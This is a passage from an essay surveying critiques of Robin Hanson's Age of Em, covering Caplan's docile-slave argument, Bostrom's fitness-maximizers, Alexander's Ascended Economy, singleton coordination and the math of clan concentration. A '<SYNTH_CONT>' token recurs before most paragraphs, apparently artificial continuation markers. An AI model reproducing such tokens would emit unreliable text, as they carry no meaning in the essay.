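The fall after the war has another possible explanation. The economist Jeff Hummel, quoted in Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners*, argues that coercion made slaves work harder or longer than they would have chosen, which raised output but lowered their welfare. Free people who preferred shorter hours would then have produced less. Even if Baptist is right about cotton, picking it is the kind of work where Hanson would expect threats to succeed, because an overseer could weigh what each person picked.

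According to a summary of the research that Blattman (2014) posted, historians also generally think that owners often profited from working slaves to death when profits were high and replacements were easy to find. Ems would be easy to replace, since an owner could start each day with a fresh copy and end it that night, as Hanson expects even free ems to do with spurs. The difficulty of replacing slaves gave owners a reason to treat them better, and copying would remove that reason.

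Caplan's main evidence that terror can motivate complex work is the Soviet atomic bomb, which Stalin's physicists built quickly while fearing execution. He concedes that Soviet and Nazi slave labor was usually unproductive, but says the camps were meant to crush enemies more than to produce goods. The bomb is a less clear example than he suggests, because the physicists had American designs stolen by spies, and those who succeeded received prizes, cars and country houses.

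Soviet prison laboratories, where arrested engineers worked under guard, are a better example for Caplan's argument. In one, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his fellow prisoners developed a successful bomber, the Tu-2. But these prisoners could hope that good work would win their release, so they worked for a reward as well as from fear, much as in Hanson's mixed arrangement. Their success shows that coerced people can do difficult creative work, but we would have to compare them with similar free engineers to show that coercion helped.

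Hanson later came to doubt that pain had been mainly a way to get more work, even on plantations. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he describes advice that Southern slave owners wrote for one another. The owners seemed to use most threats to enforce petty rules about sleep, washing, clothing, visits and church. Hanson suspects that they were displaying dominance at the expense of profit, in which case a more competitive world would have less of this behavior. The advice is weak evidence about how owners treated slaves in the fields, because owners writing for other owners had reasons to play down how hard they drove their slaves. It does suggest that some cruelty served no economic purpose, and competition might not remove that kind quickly if owners enjoyed it.

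### Would the most productive ems be docile?

An em could be a slave without being docile. Enslaved people in the American South had families, religions, jokes and grudges, and some ran away or rebelled. Caplan therefore needs a separate argument that owners would choose ems with little personality.

Hanson replies that the best evidence is the most productive people alive today. None of those he knows is robot-like, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he challenges Caplan to name some who are. He read dozens of studies of productive workers for the book and found none that recommended docility. An employer might like workers who never argue, but often also needs them to be creative, take the initiative and persuade others. Hanson compares this to height. Tall workers can reach high shelves and short ones can crawl through small tunnels, so one advantage doesn't show which height is better overall.

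Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, but he did find how psychologists relate docility to the five broad traits in the standard model of personality. They group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. People with these qualities tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new experience. Agreeable people are often more productive, neurotic people are less so, and the effect of openness varies by job. Docility is linked most strongly to neuroticism, so docile people should on average make worse workers.

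Caplan answers that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that fear would work differently on people who are not. This is a fair criticism of the studies of motivation, but it weakens the evidence on personality less, since a job that requires initiative still requires it when the worker is a slave. The averages are also a limited guide because an employer choosing from billions of people would need only a few hundred who are both brilliant and obedient, whether or not docile people are productive in general.

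Hanson also argues that Caplan's position is self-defeating. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he says owners would value docility as highly as Caplan claims only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would be a better bargain than slaves. This counts against the claim that owners would put docility above everything else, but they could still use it as a tiebreaker between equally able candidates. That would produce ems who were more obedient than most people but not robotic.

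Hanson accepts a view close to Caplan's. He told Fitch that he expects ems to be more domesticated than people today, but he denies that they would be too different for comparisons with humans to work. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them as ordinary human beings. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he adds that breaks make workers more productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that people who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships.

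Automation also counts against Caplan's case. Jobs that require only obedience are the easiest to automate, and one reader of the oarsman post expected AI to do nearly all of them. That would leave ems with work that needs human judgment. Employers could still try to tweak capable ems to make them obedient, which would weaken this argument if the tweaks did not harm the ems' judgment.

### The five-page audit

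Caplan estimated that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson thought that most of the book did not depend on whether ems were docile, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. He commented on 23 quotations and lowered his estimate to 80 percent, though he said he was not sure how to score the exercise.

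Hanson set aside four quotations. He thought Caplan had misread two, disputed only the word "participate" in another, and declined to judge the fourth. Of the remaining 19, Hanson counted 12 as wrong by Caplan's standards. Six of the 12 depended on ems being robot-like, and Hanson said that without this dispute his score would be 31 percent wrong. He got that figure by counting all six as correct. Leaving them out gives 46 percent.

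| Method of scoring | Wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan's overall judgment | no exact count | 80% |
| Hanson sets aside four quotations | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Hanson also counts the six docility items as correct | 6 of 19 | 31% |
| The six docility items left out | 6 of 13 | 46% |

These figures measure how far Caplan agrees with Hanson. He accepted seven quotations, but described three of them as "very vague, but ok". The sample is also small and uneven. The six docility items all come from pages 241 and 304, so a different draw could easily have changed the result. Still, Caplan rejected two other quotations partly because he assumed that robot-like ems would serve rich humans or own nothing. Docile slavery thus accounts for eight of the 12 disagreements, which supports his claim that a great deal depends on it.

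### What would settle the dispute

Hanson and Caplan both expect competition to favor whatever arrangement gets the most work from an em, and both think slave artisans were treated better partly because their owners could not easily judge their work. They disagree about how much employers would still not know once they could copy, test and monitor their workers. If employers knew nearly everything they needed to, threats could work even in complex jobs, and owners would have less need for ems to show initiative. Otherwise, employers would need ems who cared about doing the work well, and would have to treat them accordingly.

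Studies of humans could provide some evidence. Historians could compare Soviet prison laboratories with free design bureaus that had similar staff, equipment and assignments. Psychologists could measure submissiveness among the best performers in many occupations, since averages for ordinary workers may mislead. Experimenters could vary how well a supervisor can observe a difficult task, and see whether mild penalties or rewards produce better work as observation improves.

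Ems would provide a much better test. An employer could give the same complex job to identical copies, some free and some under threat, and could also compare copies of docile originals with copies of independent ones. These tests would take very little calendar time, and other employers would have a strong reason to adopt whichever approach earned more.

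## The case that competition would strip away human traits

Caplan's docile ems would still be human. Other critics expect competition to go further, replacing ems who resemble people with workers who care about nothing outside their jobs, and perhaps with workers who feel nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, twelve years before Hanson's book, citing Hanson's 1994 essay for the economics of copying. He was arguing against the belief that evolution tends to make things better. Life on Earth has progressed from simple organisms to conscious, talking ones, but Bostrom thinks this record proves little, because on a planet where things had gone badly, nobody would be around to observe it. He concludes that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the future will go well, though he does not predict that it will go badly.

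### Why agents with other interests would lose

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, if they are conscious and do some things for their own sake. His examples include humor, love, games, dancing, philosophy and parenting. Their rivals are "fitness-maximizers", who spend everything they have on gaining resources and reproducing.

Humans can be eudaemonic partly because evolution has not yet adapted them to modern conditions. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, yet few men do. People inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which produced enough descendants in the past. Like Hanson, Bostrom expects fast copying to let evolution catch up, so that fitness-maximizers would multiply faster than everyone else.

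A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose two groups of ems start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. One reinvests all its income, while the other spends a fraction c on things it enjoys but that earn nothing. When the first group's wealth has doubled n times,

second group's wealth ÷ first group's wealth = 2^(−c × n)

If c is one tenth and the first group's wealth doubles monthly, the second group will be a quarter as rich as the first after twenty months. It will also be about 260,000 times richer than when it started.

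Bostrom considers this a disaster even if the eudaemonic group survives, because its rivals would take resources that it could have put to better use. He also doubts that the group could protect its property from such powerful rivals forever. Someone who cares mainly that eudaemonic agents go on living well will worry much less about their share of resources shrinking than about rivals seizing their property.

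Ems who live on wages are in a weaker position than ems who own wealth. If rivals have bid wages down to what a fully devoted worker needs, an em who spends a tenth of its pay on other things cannot cover its hardware costs. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, predicting that ems would give up "frills" that did not add enough to long-run productivity to justify their expense. He counted leisure as an investment, like a new skill, and expected children to be a poor investment because adults could supply fresh perspectives more cheaply.

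Some behavior that seems useless survives competition because it advertises a hidden quality. Only a fit peacock can carry an extravagant tail, and people may tell jokes or write poetry for a similar reason. Bostrom doubts that their value as signals would preserve such activities. Many animal displays attract mates, but ems would not need mates to reproduce. Professional lenders already trust a bank statement more than a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have little need to judge it by its jokes. Hanson's ems could read the surface of one another's minds, which makes this argument more plausible. Some displays are also not worth keeping. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

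### Minds that hire out their parts

In Bostrom's more extreme scenario, researchers learn to isolate parts of an em's mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An em might first rent a module to do arithmetic, then one to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to make its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard could work with more partners, so they would earn more and spread. More efficient competitors would gradually replace ems who insisted on doing all their own thinking.

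Bostrom worries that eventually no one would be left for the modules to serve. A corporation contains conscious people, but few believe that the corporation itself feels pleasure or pain. At the other extreme, a surgeon who removes a small epileptic region from a brain does not wrong that region. An economy of only large organizations and small modules might be extremely rich and intelligent yet contain nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom returned to this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 18* summarizes it, artificial minds might lose consciousness if experience did not help them earn wages, leaving an advanced civilization with "nobody there to benefit".

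The scenario depends on two uncertain claims. One is that modules from different minds would work well together. Bostrom accepts that a language module might have to fit a particular decision-making module so closely that the most efficient mind would be about as complete as a human one. He sees no reason to count on this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The other is that the resulting systems would not be conscious. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that a colony of modules could have experiences of its own if they exchanged signals as quickly as the parts of one brain.

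None of this directly contradicts Hanson's forecast, because he assumes that nobody can yet take minds apart in this way. In 1994 he wrote that the era of ems would end once people could merge copies or split off partial minds. The outsourcers would therefore come after Hanson's ems, though perhaps not long after, since he expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time.

### Alexander's ascended economy

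In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) thinks ems would lose their humanity much sooner. He admires the book but suspects that Hanson kept his characters too relatable. He compares them to the human pilots in *Star Wars*, who still fly starfighters when drones should do it. If ems arrive at all, he expects employers to drug and alter them until they are "effectively inhuman" and no longer fall in love.

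Alexander had argued more generally in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that when competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, some will do it and the others will have to follow or lose. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this process back, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness would win if they were only 95 percent selfish. This objection is less reassuring for ems than for humans, because copies of the few who will sacrifice the most can fill a whole industry, however nice everyone else is.

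In his review of Hanson's book, Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. Automated banks later replace its shareholders, and trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies replace its customers. If every company did this, the economy could keep growing and even spread into space without benefiting anyone.

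Alexander calls this an "Ascended Economy" and says it resembles the ideas of the philosopher Nick Land. He reads Land as predicting that the economy will acquire something like a will of its own and make civilization serve growth. Alexander is horrified by this prospect but thinks Land welcomes it. In a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?*, he warns that he may have misunderstood Land and calls his own version only "inspired by" him.

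Alexander places the em economy on a spectrum between the present and this endpoint. Ems with leisure are closest to people today, and ems without leisure are further along. Beyond them are ems whose employers control their attention and sense of reward, so that they never want to think about anything but their task. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such ems and the Ascended Economy.

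His first two premises are that firms will remove a human, or a human trait, whenever doing so saves money, and that technology will keep making this possible. He adds that moral disgust will not prevent it, because employers can ignore the 99 percent of people who object and copy the 1 percent who do not. His last premise is that automation can replace owners and consumers as well as workers.

The premise about owners and consumers is the weakest, and Alexander largely gives it up in the follow-up post. He imagines a steel company that accepts payment in mining robots and a robot company that accepts payment in steel. They could trade forever without serving anyone, but nobody would have a reason to set them up. The first companies sold things to people, later ones sold things to those companies, and people provided the original investment. Alexander concludes that such a loop could form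 only by accident. A huge automated economy might instead go to absurd lengths to please a few billion humans, perhaps by bringing them glacier water from Pluto.

This makes it less likely that the economy would serve no one, but it does not help the workers. Rich humans could live on dividends from companies whose ems had no leisure and no interests of their own. Alexander still thinks Hanson's other assumptions would lead to something like an Ascended Economy if ems did not remain human. He does not expect one, because he thinks superintelligent AI would transform the world first.

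### Would useful traits survive?

Hanson answered that Alexander had accepted nearly everything the book says about an em world and disagreed mainly about how likely and how valuable it would be. This understates the disagreement, since workers who cannot fall in love are very different from the ems Hanson describes. But he also explained why he doubts that employers would produce such workers.

Hanson thinks Alexander has "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design." People have their habits and mental abilities because these helped their ancestors compete. An em's job would differ from a forager's, but Hanson expects employers to get better results by repairing and repurposing old traits than by discarding most of them. Love and sex, for example, can help people form and maintain relationships, which matter at work. He makes this prediction for the early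 em era and offers no assurances about the long term.

This is a good reason to doubt that employers would remove large parts of the mind while nobody understood how the brain worked, since they could easily damage something they needed. It is a weaker reason to expect ems to spend much time on the activities Alexander cares about, because copying would let many workers benefit from one em's rest.

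Breaks are Hanson's clearest example of a useful habit. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that a worker loses about 0.1 percent of performance per minute to mental fatigue and recovers 1 percent per minute of rest, and so needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the workday. But an em copied for a one-hour task can end when it gets tired. Alexander describes an em surgeon who sleeps well once. The operator saves that rested state and runs a new copy whenever the last one tires, so no copy needs to sleep again. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, estimates that always using copies at their peak could multiply output severalfold on short tasks.

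Hanson's plumber, who remembers a life of leisure while his copies work almost constantly, is a similar case. Ems could therefore keep the ability to enjoy leisure, as Hanson argues, but hardly ever use it, as Alexander argues.

One of Hanson's readers pointed out that an em who did the same work with 10 percent less computing power could take over an industry, and that researchers could earn a share of its wages by licensing the change. Each such change might preserve everything employers cared about, but many of them together might remove much that employers did not care about. How quickly this would happen depends on how closely the brain's useful and useless functions are tied together.

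### Would a life of work have value?

Even if Hanson and Alexander agreed about what ems would be like, they could disagree about whether such lives were good. Hanson thinks Alexander has inherited the forager's preference for leisure over work. He finds this ironic, because Alexander holds a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time. Hanson says there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of such a person, "pretty much just as he is". He thinks we should be able to see value in ems who resemble the people we admire, since most of those people are workaholics.

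These examples show that a life can be good with very little leisure. Bostrom would probably agree, since he includes scientific discovery, philosophy and literature among the things people enjoy for their own sake, and some people do them for a living. He fears a world of endless drab, repetitive work that improves "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. He has much more reason to worry about an em who checks invoices every waking hour than about one who spends those hours absorbed in a mathematical proof. Automation would probably reduce the amount of repetitive work left for ems.

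But Hanson's comparison does not address Alexander's main complaint, which is about workers whose employers have left them unable to want anything but work. People admire workaholics partly for pursuing goals they chose, and most workaholics could have chosen differently. Hanson replies that "thoughtless workers" would not be the most productive in the early em era. If this prediction is wrong, our respect for hard-working people gives us little reason to value the thoughtless workers who would replace them.

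Alexander accepts that the present would horrify people from earlier centuries. He also finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where ems happily work eighteen hours a day. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also had plenty of food and full employment. Still, Alexander thinks people may defend their own values even if they know those values are "provincial and arbitrary".

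He is especially impatient with people who approve of all future values in advance, because he thinks they imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a story set in an otherwise ordinary science-fiction future where rape is permitted and people regard objections to it as bigotry. The story made readers furious with its author. The example shows that a society's approval of itself doesn't prove that it is good, which limits what readers can learn from Hanson's advice to see the em world as its residents would. Bostrom makes a related point about evolution. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but nobody would call that a good result.

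Hanson does not claim that the fittest outcome is the best. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he writes that he "cannot confidently say" people are wrong if they study their likely descendants in detail and still want to disown them. So he and Alexander differ on values mainly over how much weight to give a first reaction of horror.

### Coordination as a remedy

If competition did favor agents with no other interests, eudaemonic agents who chose on their own to live differently would just lose sooner. Bostrom considers preventing fitness-maximizers from appearing. Careful checks could stop random copying errors, but ems would also change as they learned and acquired new abilities. And some people alive today would gladly give up leisure for more copies of themselves.

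Bostrom therefore recommends changing what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. He prefers this to a ban because outsourcing would be very productive for some tasks, and eudaemonic agents could benefit from the wealth it created. He doubts that a free market alone would protect them. Everyone might want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so most would leave others to pay.

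A single country could not sustain such a policy for long, because countries that did not tax their most efficient workers would overtake it. Its leaders might abandon the tax in advance if they foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. He acknowledges that a singleton might also make oppression global and permanent.

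Hanson agreed in 1994 that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban on ems would only delay them until another country built them. He thought even a world government might fail, since people could use encryption to hide illegal copying. He preferred to tax ems and compensate those who lost out, though he noted that this would take money from poor copies and give it to richer people. Bostrom's tax has a different purpose, but officials could collect either tax only if they knew which ems were running. In an io9 interview, Hanson warned that even a minimum wage might need draconian enforcement.

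A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* suggested a way to limit copying without forbidding it. Each family of copies would receive one vote and a fixed share of the economy, and would pay for its own members, so reckless copying would make only that family poorer. Another commenter objected that families who enjoyed their leisure would still have to defend their share against more efficient ones. If a single authority protected them all, the arrangement would still amount to a singleton.

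Shulman thinks ems could make enforcement easier. A government could test one em thoroughly for loyalty, copy it to staff an entire police force, and replace each officer with a fresh copy after a short period. There could be one officer for every resident. Countries that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The teams would send only short public messages, so they couldn't pass on secrets, and would regularly be returned to an earlier saved state. Shulman admits that the same methods could sustain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

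Hanson is skeptical. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that teams and firms can get their members to share values, but nations do this less well and the world hardly at all. Even people with identical values can fail to coordinate, and he thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Constantly replacing workers with copies of a single em would also lose much of what they had learned. This objection is stronger for a whole economy than for a police force, whose officers might not need to learn much between replacements.

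Hanson's scenario also requires a lot of policing, against mind theft and broken clan contracts. Illegal copying would be harder to detect than theft, because the employer, the lender and the em might all want to keep it secret. But large populations of illegal copies would be hard to hide, because they would need a lot of power and cooling. A government might therefore prevent any one line of copies from taking over the economy, even if it couldn't stop every illegal copy.

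Such a government might also arrive too late. Shulman warns that competition could give ems "quite inhuman values" before anyone built a singleton, and those ems would then decide what it protected. He therefore recommends selecting and testing the first ems very carefully.

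## How few people would supply the em population

Hanson, Caplan and Alexander all expect employers to copy very few people. If they are right, those people's temperaments could shape the em world as much as any trait typical of productive people.

### Why copying concentrates work

Today the world's best tax accountant can take on only so many clients, so everyone else has to hire someone less able, and many ordinary accountants make a living. An em accountant could be copied for every client, so no employer would have to hire someone less able. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk, therefore expected each type of task to have only a limited number of sources. Employers would also save little by hiring less able ems, because all em wages would be close to running costs.

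Clans that were already common would also have an advantage. In the talk, Hanson imagines an em who walks into a meeting and finds George there. The em has never met this copy of George but knows his history, personality and tastes from years of dealing with other copies. According to the book's chapter summaries, the leading clans would know one another very well and discriminate against less common ones. A newcomer might therefore have to be clearly better than George to replace him.

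### What Hanson's numbers count

Hanson has given several estimates of how many people would supply the em workforce. In his 1994 essay, he thought that copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job if scanning was very expensive or computers were cheap enough to run even the earliest ems very fast. In the 2012 talk, he said that most ems might come from "maybe 300 humans". He again said a few hundred in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) and on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, where he added that employers would want only these few even if ten billion people were available. In the book, he estimates that 1,000 clans would supply most ems and earn most of the wages.

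These figures are Hanson's estimates of how many people would supply *most* of the workforce, and they don't limit how many people technicians would scan. Thousands of others might become ems and find little demand for their copies. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, instead reports that Hanson expects only a few hundred to a thousand brains to be uploaded.

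The estimates are closer than they look. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there are 1,000 clans and that their sizes follow Zipf's law, so that the second-largest clan is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. The share of all ems who belong to the m largest clans is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000)

The largest clan would supply 13 percent of all ems, the largest 36 clans 56 percent, and the largest 300 clans 84 percent. "A few dozen", "a few hundred" and "a thousand" could therefore all describe the number of clans that supply this population.

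Hanson has not said that clan sizes would follow this exact pattern. In an Overcoming Bias post on inequality, he notes that the sizes of cities and firms roughly follow it today, but he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation more heavily, as a few brands dominate a type of product. He cites data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. In most product categories, the few biggest brands held most of the market, though none held more than 75 percent. He doubts that any clan would make up more than a third of all ems.

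### How much better the best would be

Concentration depends partly on how far the best person at a job outperforms the next best. In the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson assumes a normal distribution, in which the best of ten billion people should be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average. Combining this with how widely wages vary today, he estimates that the best person at any task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only about 3 percent more productive than the second best and 5 percent more than the third.

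These estimates may be too low for difficult jobs. Hanson points out that most human traits have more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts. *The Best and the Rest*, a chapter from a book on hiring, reports that a star on an assembly line is about 40 percent more productive than a typical worker, and that the gap grows steeply with job complexity, reaching 240 percent for life insurance sales. The assembly-line star is about two standard deviations above average. If the insurance star is too, and the pattern continues to the extreme, the world's best insurance seller would outsell the second best by about 9 percent.

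But sales figures also reflect luck, and an em's copies would inherit only the skill. An insurance seller with a rich territory may look far better than an equally able colleague. *How much does performance differ between people?* separates the performance an employer could have predicted from the performance people achieved. Only predictable differences help an employer decide whom to copy.

Employers can also be bad at spotting talent. *Misidentifying talent* describes how baseball teams spent a century giving too much weight to height and race when choosing players, although performance is easier to measure in baseball than in almost any other job. Em employers could compare candidates better by giving copies of them the same work under the same conditions, as often as they liked. But they could test only people who had already been scanned, so old prejudices could still determine who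 was available to test.

### Would the best at one job be the best at others?

A handful of clans could do all the work if a few people were best at everything, but that is unlikely even when jobs call for similar abilities. A correlation, r, measures how closely two things go together, and is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. If ability at two jobs correlates at r, the world's best person at one should be about 6.4 × r standard deviations above average at the other. At a correlation of 0.5 that is 3.2 standard deviations, which is excellent, but about seven million of the ten billion people would be better at the other job. Even at 0.9, around 40 people would be better.

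An employer would not always bother to find them. Finding, scanning and training a specialist costs the same whether employers then want ten copies or ten million. A large trade could easily pay for its own specialists, while a small one might make do with a good generalist from a familiar clan. Very roughly,

number of clans = J × k ÷ m

where J is the number of distinct kinds of job, k is how many clans share each job, and m is how many kinds of job a typical clan does. With 1,000 kinds of job and three clans in each, there would be 1,000 clans if each did three kinds of job and 300 if each did ten. Hanson's two main figures could therefore differ only in how versatile the clans are. Automation would lower J. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that his scenario needs ems to be the best choice for only a substantial fraction of tasks, with other software doing the rest.

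### What selection would do to other traits

Hanson's portrait of ems relies on traits that tend to go with productivity. Extreme selection can turn a weak tendency into a large difference. As an illustration, suppose that productivity is a single, normally distributed trait and that employers copy the top 1,000 of eight billion people. These people are one in eight million, and the least productive of them is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. If some other trait correlates with productivity at r, and the relationship is a straight line all the way up, then

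expected level of the other trait = 5.2 × r

in standard deviations above its own mean. Individuals would still vary around this level almost as much as people do now unless r was high. The table shows the result for someone just inside the top 1,000.

| Correlation with productivity | Expected level of the trait | Chance of being below the human average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 standard deviations above average | 30% |
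| 0.2 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.2 is easy to overlook in an ordinary office, but it would make the average em more conscientious, for example, than about five people in six. Hanson's predictions about ems therefore don't require strong correlations, which supports his method. There would still be exceptions, since one original in seven would be less conscientious than the average human.

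The difficulty is the assumption that the relationship stays linear at the extreme. A study of 1,000 randomly chosen workers would probably include nobody more than about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so it cannot show what happens at 5.2. A trait might also help ordinary workers for reasons that do not apply to the best. Conscientious people turn up on time and finish what they start, but nearly everyone with a chance of being the best in the world may already do that, so something else would decide who wins. Some traits might even have the opposite effect among the best workers. For example, agreeable people may make better colleagues in most offices, but the world's best negotiator may be rather disagreeable.

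In the 2012 talk, Hanson also expected employers to choose workers who were well adapted to life as an em. The best surgeon alive might be miserable as one of a million copies, and a very good surgeon who didn't mind might do better work. If such adaptability mattered a great deal, today's correlations would be less informative about ems, because they describe productivity in today's jobs.

### Why individual quirks would matter

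A reader who reviewed the book on the website Hardcover objected that if several hundred people supplied most of the population, their peculiarities would matter more than general trends. The objection can be checked with a standard measure of diversity, the effective number of clans:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is one clan's share of the population. A thousand clans of equal size have an effective number of 1,000. If their sizes follow Zipf's law, the effective number is only about 34, because the big clans count for so much. With 300 clans it is 24, so it makes little difference which of Hanson's figures is right. How unequal the clans are matters far more. Suppose the second-largest clan in an occupation is a quarter of the size of the largest, the third is a ninth, and so on, which is about as lopsided as Hanson thinks product markets are. The occupation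 would then be only as varied as two or three equal clans.

The average of a trait over 34 people would typically miss the average of the group they came from by about 0.17 standard deviations (one divided by the square root of 34). A trait that correlates with productivity at 0.2 should shift by a full standard deviation, so the quirks of those 34 people would be very unlikely to hide the shift. If the correlation were only 0.02, the expected shift would be 0.1 standard deviations, and there would be about a one in four chance that the em population differed from humans in the opposite direction.

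The reader's objection is therefore valid for weak trends and for traits unrelated to productivity, but not for moderately strong trends, as long as the correlations hold at the extremes. For example, if the founder of the largest clan hated music or loved puns, more than one em in eight would start out the same way.

### Reasons for more variety

Employers would have reason to avoid relying on one clan, even the best, because a clan with no close rival could charge more. Hanson calculates that if the best clan competed fully with the second best, its 3 percent advantage would give each member about 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour day. If the top two clans agreed not to undercut each other and competed only with the third, members of the best clan could take 30 extra minutes and members of the second best 10. Such deals would be easier to make among two or three clans than among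 twenty. Bayesian Investor asks whether clans' ability to limit competition would leave wages 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at the higher figure. At 50 percent, employers would have a strong reason to pay for scanning and training new rivals.

Copies of one person would also tend to make the same mistakes. A bank that used a single clan for every lending decision might repeat the same error in many loans. If one clan kept a firm's accounts, the firm would want a different clan to audit them, since Hanson expects favoritism within clans to be a worse problem than favoritism within families is now. He also expects successful teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking.

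Hanson's account of teams may conflict with his estimate of 300 clans. In the 2012 talk he suggests that ems would find most of their friends and lovers within teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand, and that a team would usually avoid having two copies of the same person. If every em belonged to a team of 1,000 with no duplicates, each clan could supply at most 0.1 percent of ems, and 300 clans could supply at most 30 percent. Teams of a hundred would fit his estimate but would still limit each clan to 1 percent. The conflict is smaller if most ems are short-lived spurs, because members of a popular clan could each split into far more spurs than their teammates.

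Laws could reduce or increase this concentration. A government might cap the size of clans, or admit only ems whose originals were its own citizens, which would give each country its own leading clans. But the Hardcover reviewer suggests that copying a single great specialist could create more opportunities for occupational licensing, if the clan could reliably prevent unauthorized copies. Licensing would help the clans that already held licenses.

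### Who would agree to be scanned

Employers could copy only people who had been scanned, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects the law in nearly every country to treat destructive scanning of a healthy person as murder (*Will young ems be created?*, 2016). Even where it was legal, a person at the height of a successful career would have to give up a human body and perhaps a family.

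Suppose only one person in a thousand would agree, and willingness is unrelated to ability. The pool would fall from eight billion people to eight million, and the best of them should be about 5.2 standard deviations above average instead of 6.4. With the spread of productivity that Hanson assumes, the best willing worker would be about a quarter less productive than the best worker overall. Employers would therefore have good reason to offer reluctant stars better terms.

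The effect on personality could be larger. The most willing 0.1% of people are, on average, 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for willingness. By the same arithmetic as before, a trait that correlates with willingness at 0.3 would be about one standard deviation higher among volunteers than among people in general. Choosing the 1,000 most productive people would have about the same effect on a trait that correlates with productivity at 0.2. Volunteers might be unusually comfortable with risk, have few close ties, or already be dying. They would probably also believe that a copy of them would *be* them. Hanson expects ems to be calm about the end of any one copy, and selecting for willingness might produce that attitude from the start.

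Another possible source of ems is cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains a company has preserved after legal death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early ems might come from this group if permission to use their brains was easier to get. The group would be tiny and made up of people who had chosen something similar to emulation years before, and it might include few of the world's best workers.

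The first volunteers' traits would last longer if later arrivals could not displace them. The Hardcover reviewer expects the first ems to be unusual but not very important in the long run. In his 1994 essay, however, Hanson argued that early ems might have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. He thought delaying the technology would increase this advantage, because computers would be cheaper by then, so the first ems could run faster and make more copies.

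Hanson predicts that em minds would grow inflexible with age, so early clans might not keep their advantage permanently. At typical em speeds, a few centuries of experience would pass in a few calendar months. An early clan could restart from a younger saved copy and keep its reputation, but it would have to repeat much of the training.

### Scanning the young

Hanson expects later scans to be of young people, who are better able to learn. He said in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that he was already too old to have a chance of starting a successful clan. Bayesian Investor agrees that people who became ems as children would adapt better to em life and so be more productive. He calls this bad news for anyone who hopes to upload as an adult and earn a living.

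Employers can't judge children on their careers. If childhood tests predict adult productivity with a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 most promising children should grow up to be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, far below the 5.2 that employers could get by choosing adults on their records. Employers could recover much of this loss by scanning many children, training them in different ways and copying only those who turned out best. Hanson therefore expects employers to want trainees' results to vary widely, because one great success can make up for many failures, though someone would have to support the trainees who failed or end them.

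The kinds of children who became ems would depend on how companies got around the law. Bayesian Investor considers several possibilities:

- Companies might scan children who had died and whose parents had chosen cryonics. Alcor, a cryonics organization, seemed in 2016 to have preserved only one person under 21, so a few parents' decisions could determine which personalities became common.
- Rich people who became ems might want to bring their children with them.
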